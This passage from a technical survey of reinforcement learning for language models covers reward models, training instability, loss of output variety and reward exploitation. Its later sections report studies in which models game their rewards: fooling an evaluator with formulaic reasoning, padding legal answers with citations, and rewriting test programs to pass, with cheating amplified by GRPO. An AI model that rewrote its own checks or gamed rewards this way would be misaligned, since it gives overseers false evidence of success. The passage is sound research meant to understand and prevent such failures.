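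For the third stage, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning problem from the stage 2 model and kept only the correct ones. It checked answers with a rule where possible, and otherwise had an earlier DeepSeek model compare them with a reference solution. It also removed samples with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning. It then trained the original base model, rather than the stage 2 model, on the remaining samples, which passed on the solutions found by reinforcement learning but not its worst side effects.

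Creating this dataset took about 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours used for R1-Zero and R1 together. DeepSeek also trained six smaller models on the same 800,000 filtered examples.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that these models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes extra computation and complicates the process. For general requests, where no verifier was available, DeepSeek used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

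An earlier DeepSeek model supplied the comparisons for the helpfulness reward, so the word "preference" is a little misleading here. The model compared each pair of answers four times, with the order randomised, and DeepSeek kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model would not learn to give higher scores to long ones. During training, the helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it.

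These precautions were not enough for a long run. DeepSeek published a graph in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek therefore used the learned rewards only in the last 400 steps. The graph is direct evidence of over-optimisation in a large commercial model, but it shows only that the policy lost programming ability, not whether people liked its everyday answers less.

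The usual restraints were weak in this recipe. In the first GRPO stage the KL coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how far the policy could move between replacements but not over the whole run. The clip was also very loose, with ε set to 10 rather than Llama 2's 0.2, because a tighter limit cut off the gradient for too many tokens. DeepSeek kept most of these settings for the last stage, so the main protection against a faulty reward was the short duration of preference training.

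### Learned rewards in products and rubrics

A later report, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes how Meta trained the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, a task for which no verifier exists. Meta built 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, starting from Llama 3.1. In each cycle, it collected new conversations and human comparisons, retrained the reward models, and then trained the next chat model using filtered fine-tuning (a selection method), DPO and reinforcement learning.

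The team trained two 70-billion-parameter reward models on the comparisons. One scores each answer separately, and these scores guide the reinforcement learning. The other compares two answers and picks the better. The team considered win rates from both models when choosing which version to release, so a policy that had exploited the first model also had to do well under the second. This gives only partial protection against such exploitation, because both models learned from the same comparisons and started from the same weights.

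The team also filtered the comparisons before training. It could drop a pair if the two answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would be less likely to learn to favour longer or more decorated answers.

Meta also had feedback from users' behaviour. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would, for example, continue the conversation, react with a thumbs-up or ask for a new answer. These signals were noisy, and the team used only two of them, continuing and the thumbs-up, and only to select answers for filtered fine-tuning. They write that how to use such signals in reinforcement learning is still an open question. This approach is cautious because it uses the least reliable rewards only to select among answers the model has already written, and uses human comparisons to guide the training that can change the policy more.

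For filtered fine-tuning, the team rebuilt the dataset from the latest user traffic at every update to keep the training samples close to what the current model would write. The same closeness gave repeated sampling an advantage in the controlled comparisons.

Meta tested the released versions on randomly chosen groups of users for seven days at a time. Seven of eight new versions increased engagement over the baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These tests are larger and more realistic than a panel of crowdworkers can provide. But the versions differ in data, reward models and training, so none of the gain can be attributed specifically to reinforcement learning or to filtering. Engagement is also only a proxy for the quality of a character's answers, because users may keep talking to it for other reasons.

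Other developers have changed the form of the reward. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, often written for one particular prompt. A judge model checks each criterion, and the results add up to the reward. For the wine stain, a rubric could ask whether the answer names a cleaning agent, gives the steps in order and warns against hot water. An apology without advice would fail all three. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that developers now widely use rubrics and checklists for research assistants, health questions and scientific reasoning. It argues that reward hacking often arises because a single number combines too many goals, and that separate criteria make it clearer what the policy is rewarded for.

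The judge can still be wrong about any criterion, and a policy can learn to satisfy the wording of a rubric without doing what the rubric was meant to measure. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes three responses. AdvancedIF's developers replaced the general-purpose judge with one trained on human annotations of rubric checks. DR Tulu's developers kept adding negative rules during training, each aimed at an exploit that had just appeared. The developers of StitchCUDA, which writes code for graphics processors, combined the rubric with a test that runs the code, so a program that looks right but does not work gets no reward.

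It is unclear how common each of these practices is inside the leading companies. Nie and colleagues describe the development of conversational models as largely opaque, and the companies that publish a recipe choose which parts to describe.

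## Cases of instability and exploited rewards

Researchers call a training run unstable for at least three different reasons. The optimiser can diverge, damaging the policy so badly that even the reward it is maximising falls. The policy can converge on an exploit of the reward model, so that the reward rises while the outputs become useless. Or the outputs can lose variety, so that the policy gives much the same answer every time, possibly a good one. A falling training reward suggests divergence, but a rising one is consistent with either of the other two problems, so researchers have to check the outputs to distinguish them.

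A documented run can show that a failure happens and how it develops, but not how often. *SimHack* (2026) covers 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems. When a policy began to exploit its reward depended on the training recipe, the starting model's inclination to cheat, and chance. The project's simulator predicted this timing more accurately than even five real runs of a recipe did. Published cases probably also overrepresent failures, because many papers on unstable training propose a remedy, and a remedy looks best where the standard method fails. In *Predictable GRPO* (2026), GRPO stayed stable on school mathematics with all three models and both group sizes tested.

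### Optimisers that diverge

Policy gradients can diverge because they learn from bad answers. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, analyse a simple case in which right answers earn +1, wrong answers earn −1, and training keeps reusing answers from an earlier policy μ. Without any correction, training then maximises

Σ μ(y) log π(y) over right answers − Σ μ(y) log π(y) over wrong answers

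The objective's sum over right answers cannot exceed zero, but its sum over wrong answers has no upper limit, because log π(y) falls towards minus infinity as an answer becomes rarer. Cutting a wrong answer's probability from 0.01% to 0.0001% raises the objective as much as cutting it from 1% to 0.01%, although it makes almost no difference to users. The weights therefore keep moving towards extreme values, which eventually damages the rest of the policy. With fresh samples this effect weakens, because the policy hardly ever generates such rare answers.

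Le Roux and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics with a verifier. As the policy moved away from the one that had generated the samples, plain REINFORCE lost much of its accuracy. PPO merely stopped improving, because clipping had cut off the gradient. Clipping does not make unlimited reuse of a batch safe. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GRPO remained stable when it used each batch four times but became unstable at about eight.

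Filtered fine-tuning leaves out the wrong answers, so its objective has an upper limit and it cannot diverge in this way. But it stays closer to the policy that generated the samples and needs new ones sooner.

YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, trace the damage to individual tokens. Suppose the policy gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the answer is wrong. If the policy sampled the 70% token, the update shifts some of that token's probability to the other two, and the policy becomes more random. If it sampled the 10% token, the update lowers the probabilities of both the 10% and 20% tokens and raises that of the 70% token, so the policy becomes less random.

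One study trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a verifier, using one kind of update at a time. Penalising only likely tokens led the model to produce random text. Penalising only unlikely tokens helped at first but led to confident repetition. Rewarding only unlikely tokens also led to collapse, while rewarding only likely ones was stable but soon stopped improving the model. A stricter clip did not reliably help, because it mainly blocked updates to unlikely tokens.

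Their remedy keeps GRPO's group comparison but ignores every answer with a negative advantage. Training stayed stable with three model families on four tasks, while GRPO collapsed in one of these settings and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, in several. However, the remedy sometimes scored lower than GRPO. On new competition problems, one of the three models scored more than six points lower than it did with GRPO.

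RAFT++, which also trains only on correct answers, drifted towards very short answers in the same study. It gives each answer the same total weight, so each token in a short answer gets more weight than each token in a long one.

PPO can also fail because of its value function. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a run at ByteDance in which accuracy fell from the start and answers became much shorter, although the reward came from a verifier that did not score length. Developers often start the value function as a copy of a reward model, which is trained to score only finished answers and gives unfinished ones low scores. The predicted value therefore rises as an answer gets longer.

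PPO credits each token with later rises in value, weighted 5% less for each additional token of distance. If the value rises by 0.01 at every token, a token early in a long answer gets an unearned advantage of about 0.20, while one five places from the end gets only about 0.05. The policy therefore learned to favour early tokens and stopped writing long solutions. Yuan and colleagues first trained the value function on answers from a fixed policy, and also stopped discounting the final reward for earlier tokens. Together, these changes raised the score on AIME problems from 5.6 to 49.0.

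GRPO can be less stable than PPO even though, like filtered fine-tuning, it has no value function that could fail. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that when agents were trained to use a search tool with rewards from verifiers, GRPO's reward collapsed abruptly, while PPO was steadier in comparable settings.

Two details of how updates are computed can also destabilise training. When a correctness reward includes a small length penalty, the answers in a GRPO group can become almost equal in length and score. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation of their scores then turns small differences in length into large updates. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) identifies this as one path to a collapse in answer length. The software that generates answers can also assign different probabilities to tokens than the software that trains on them. *LongCat-Next*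 (2026) describes tokens that had a probability above 40% during generation but about 1% during training. Even one such token could ruin a sequence, and batches with more of them had larger gradients and more random outputs. Discarding the affected samples kept this noise out of training.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) provides the clearest case with a learned reward model. A KL penalty and other stabilising measures extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but training was stable without them when the reward model had 72 billion parameters. Errors in the reward may therefore cause some instability that looks like a fault in the optimiser, although the two experiments also started from different policies.

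### Outputs that lose variety

Policy gradients reinforce an answer when the policy samples it, so a common correct answer gains more than a rare one. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves in a simplified setting that a correct answer's gain is proportional to its starting probability. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) demonstrates the effect with a tiny policy that has three equally correct answers. Even when all three began with the same probability, one gained a lead by chance, and GRPO trained the policy to produce almost nothing else. Accuracy stayed high throughout. A group of 64 samples misses an answer with a probability of 0.5% about 73% of the time, so an answer that has become rare seldom gets a chance to recover.

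Filtered fine-tuning shares this problem. With unlimited data, one round that kept every correct answer would preserve their relative proportions. With 30 samples per prompt, however, an answer the policy gives 2% of the time has a 55% chance of not being sampled, and it may never appear in later rounds. Keeping only the answer that a learned reward model scores highest removes even more answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) argues that repeated rounds can make a model settle on patterns that score well, even unnatural ones. Llama 2's loss of rhyming ability over successive rounds may be a related failure.

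*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) compares two ways of using the same set of solutions, collected by rejection sampling from a base model. Adding them to the policy-gradient updates, with a correction for their age, made training unstable and could cause the reward to collapse. Supervised training on them before reinforcement learning avoided this instability, but it made the policy less varied and lowered its later success rate over 64 attempts.

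Variety can also disappear when the optimiser works perfectly. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that KL-penalised training on human preferences greatly overrepresents the majority's choice. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to B, and the reference policy gives each half the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a KL coefficient β of 0.1, exponential tilting multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.41/0.1), so the policy gives A about 98% of the time.

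A stage other than reinforcement learning often removes most of the variety in a model's answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models, from successive stages of training. It sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety. The reinforcement learning stage used a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty.

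| Version | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The supervised stage of the Think model used reasoning written by two other models, so the large loss of variety there does not measure what filtering a model's own samples would do. Some of the lost variety also had no value because it consisted of wrong answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the loss on a set of basic programming problems, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions.

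Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that losing variety in solution strategies can later destroy accuracy. They trained Qwen and Phi models with a verifier, using five methods: GRPO, two variants of it, and GRPO with each of two penalties for moving away from a reference policy. With every method, accuracy on competition mathematics rose and later fell abruptly. They attribute the fall to training that favours one strategy until too few remain to solve the range of problems. A fixed KL penalty is not guaranteed to prevent this. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the next one's by 0.2 and the penalty coefficient β is 0.02, the penalised optimum still favours the best by about 22,000 to 1.

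Their remedy prompts the policy to try several named methods and balances its progress on each. Runs with this remedy did not collapse, and they scored up to 13.4 points higher than the strongest alternatives. This supports the explanation, but the remedy also changes the prompts, so preserved variety may not be the only reason it works. RL-Zero's retained variety does not refute the explanation, since Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in the meaning of answers rather than in solution methods.

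### Exploits under reinforcement learning

A policy collapses onto an exploit because training reinforces the high-scoring samples that contain it, which makes the exploit more common in the next set of samples. This cycle repeats with each batch under PPO and GRPO, and with each round under filtered fine-tuning. It usually slows only when nearly every sample contains the exploit and the scores no longer differ.

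In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from a language model that answered questions about each solution, such as whether it was correct. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to write formulaic reasoning that led the evaluator to approve wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes a slide-making agent that, after 1,000 steps of GRPO, spent all 35 turns calling a tool that reviews the slides. It made no slides but still earned a small positive reward. Some process reward models have similarly driven policies to give near-empty answers.

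The legal-reasoning case has more complete measurements, but its reward was not learned. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used a weighted sum of an answer's citation count, legal-term count and length, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 after putting the three on a common scale. This reward does not depend on whether the answer is right. They used GRPO with a KL penalty to train Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no questions from 16 legal tasks, and tested it on 320 other questions. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

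| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |

The proxy reward rose steadily from about −0.5 to 1.7. Accuracy fell because the model stopped answering yes or no, so the drop is weak evidence of whether it became worse at law. The 65.7% figure is based on only about 35 answers, and the equivalent figure on a smaller test set was lower, at one correct answer out of five.

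The length limit may have caused some or all of the failure. The formula rewarded answers of up to about 308 words, but the limit of 256 tokens allowed fewer. Answers averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so the limit may have cut many off before the final line. Sahoo and Shenk have not yet tested the trained model with a higher limit, which would show whether it had learned to avoid committing itself. They also trained only one model with one random seed.

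The KL penalty gave little protection. By step 45 of 476, accuracy on the smaller test set had fallen to 33%, but the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, so with β at 0.02 the penalty subtracted almost nothing from the reward. A warning score that Sahoo and Shenk designed to detect lawyerly style also failed, because it depended almost entirely on length and reached its maximum when the answers reached their maximum length.

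They did not test selection. One answer in ten already lacked the final line before training, so a best-of-64 batch would usually contain several such answers, and a reward that favours length could easily rank one of them highest.

### Exploits under selection

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied action selection for a simulated robot arm. At each decision, a policy used camera images and an instruction to propose up to 75 short sequences of actions. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence, and a formula, rather than a learned reward model, scored the prediction for safety and progress. Khattar and colleagues introduced errors into this simulator, either by adding noise of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. The environment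 where the arm carried out the chosen actions had no such errors.

On average across 60 tasks and the three kinds of error, selection still helped a little. Going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, the same change raised safe completion to 49.8% and lowered violations to 4.5%. The errors eliminated about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in violations.

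Performance on some tasks got worse as the number of candidates, n, grew. In the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, with an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, although a rerun with more repetitions showed a similar fall. In a task with a frying pan, the predicted score of the chosen actions rose from 0.12 to 0.20 between 5 and 75 candidates, while their accurate score fell from just above zero to just below it.

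Khattar and colleagues counted the chosen actions that the simulator had wrongly predicted to be safe. As n grew, the count rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong arm. Rejecting every action with a predicted violation would not have removed these actions, because the simulator predicted no violations for them.

Soft best-of-n, which sometimes picks a candidate other than the top one, reduced the damage. The table compares it with ordinary best-of-n at 75 candidates, using the setting the researchers highlight for each error.

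| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, best-of-n | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-n | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so chance could explain much of a four-point difference. Choosing the best of four settings on the same episodes also inflates the soft method's result. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit of having candidates to choose from. Changing the weights of safety and progress helped in the tasks near human hands but made results worse across the tasks with the weak arm.

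Khattar and colleagues cite two other robot studies from 2026 that did use learned rewards. Luo and colleagues found that optimising against a learned visual critic can make a robot act on the wrong object more often. Bakshi and Bose found that planning with rewards learned from human preferences can cut the true return by up to 76%. They also found that best-of-n with such a reward can do worse than taking a single action.

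### Exploits that pass a filter

Filtered fine-tuning can pass on an exploit without making it visible. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with a program that tests the solution, and it can edit both. The reward comes from this test program, not a learned model. A model can earn it by solving the problem, changing the target or rewriting the test to approve anything. The researchers could also check the arithmetic themselves, so they could measure true success exactly.

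They first trained eight models with GRPO directly. Only two learned to cheat, and the other six became better at the game. In a second experiment, they collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. They kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Because cheating solutions pass by design, they remained after filtering and made up about 1.2% of the examples.

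Models that had previously resisted cheating still barely cheated after supervised training on these examples. During the GRPO that followed, two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all. The models also seem to have learned a particular cheating method from the examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as in its examples, while a 3-billion-parameter model that discovered cheating through GRPO alone changed the target.

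GRPO can amplify such a rare behaviour quickly because cheating works on every problem, including those the model cannot solve. If seven of eight answers are honest failures and one is a cheat, the cheat gets an advantage of +2.6 and each honest attempt gets a negative advantage. Without the supervised examples, most of these models may never have sampled a cheat for GRPO to reinforce.

When the researchers removed the cheating examples before supervised training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero throughout the same GRPO run, and true success reached about 78%, the highest of any condition. Penalising cheats during GRPO also kept the cheating rate below 20% and let true success recover. Instructions not to alter the test suppressed cheating too, but the stricter version reduced true success to zero.

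The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model judged to be cheating rose from 3% to 38% after both stages of training. These models learned from another model's solutions, whereas filtered fine-tuning often uses a model's own, but in both cases the filter keeps any exploit that the reward accepts. Removing the cheats was easy here because a program could check the arithmetic exactly. A developer who filters with a learned reward model usually has no such check and would have to find the exploits by reading the examples.
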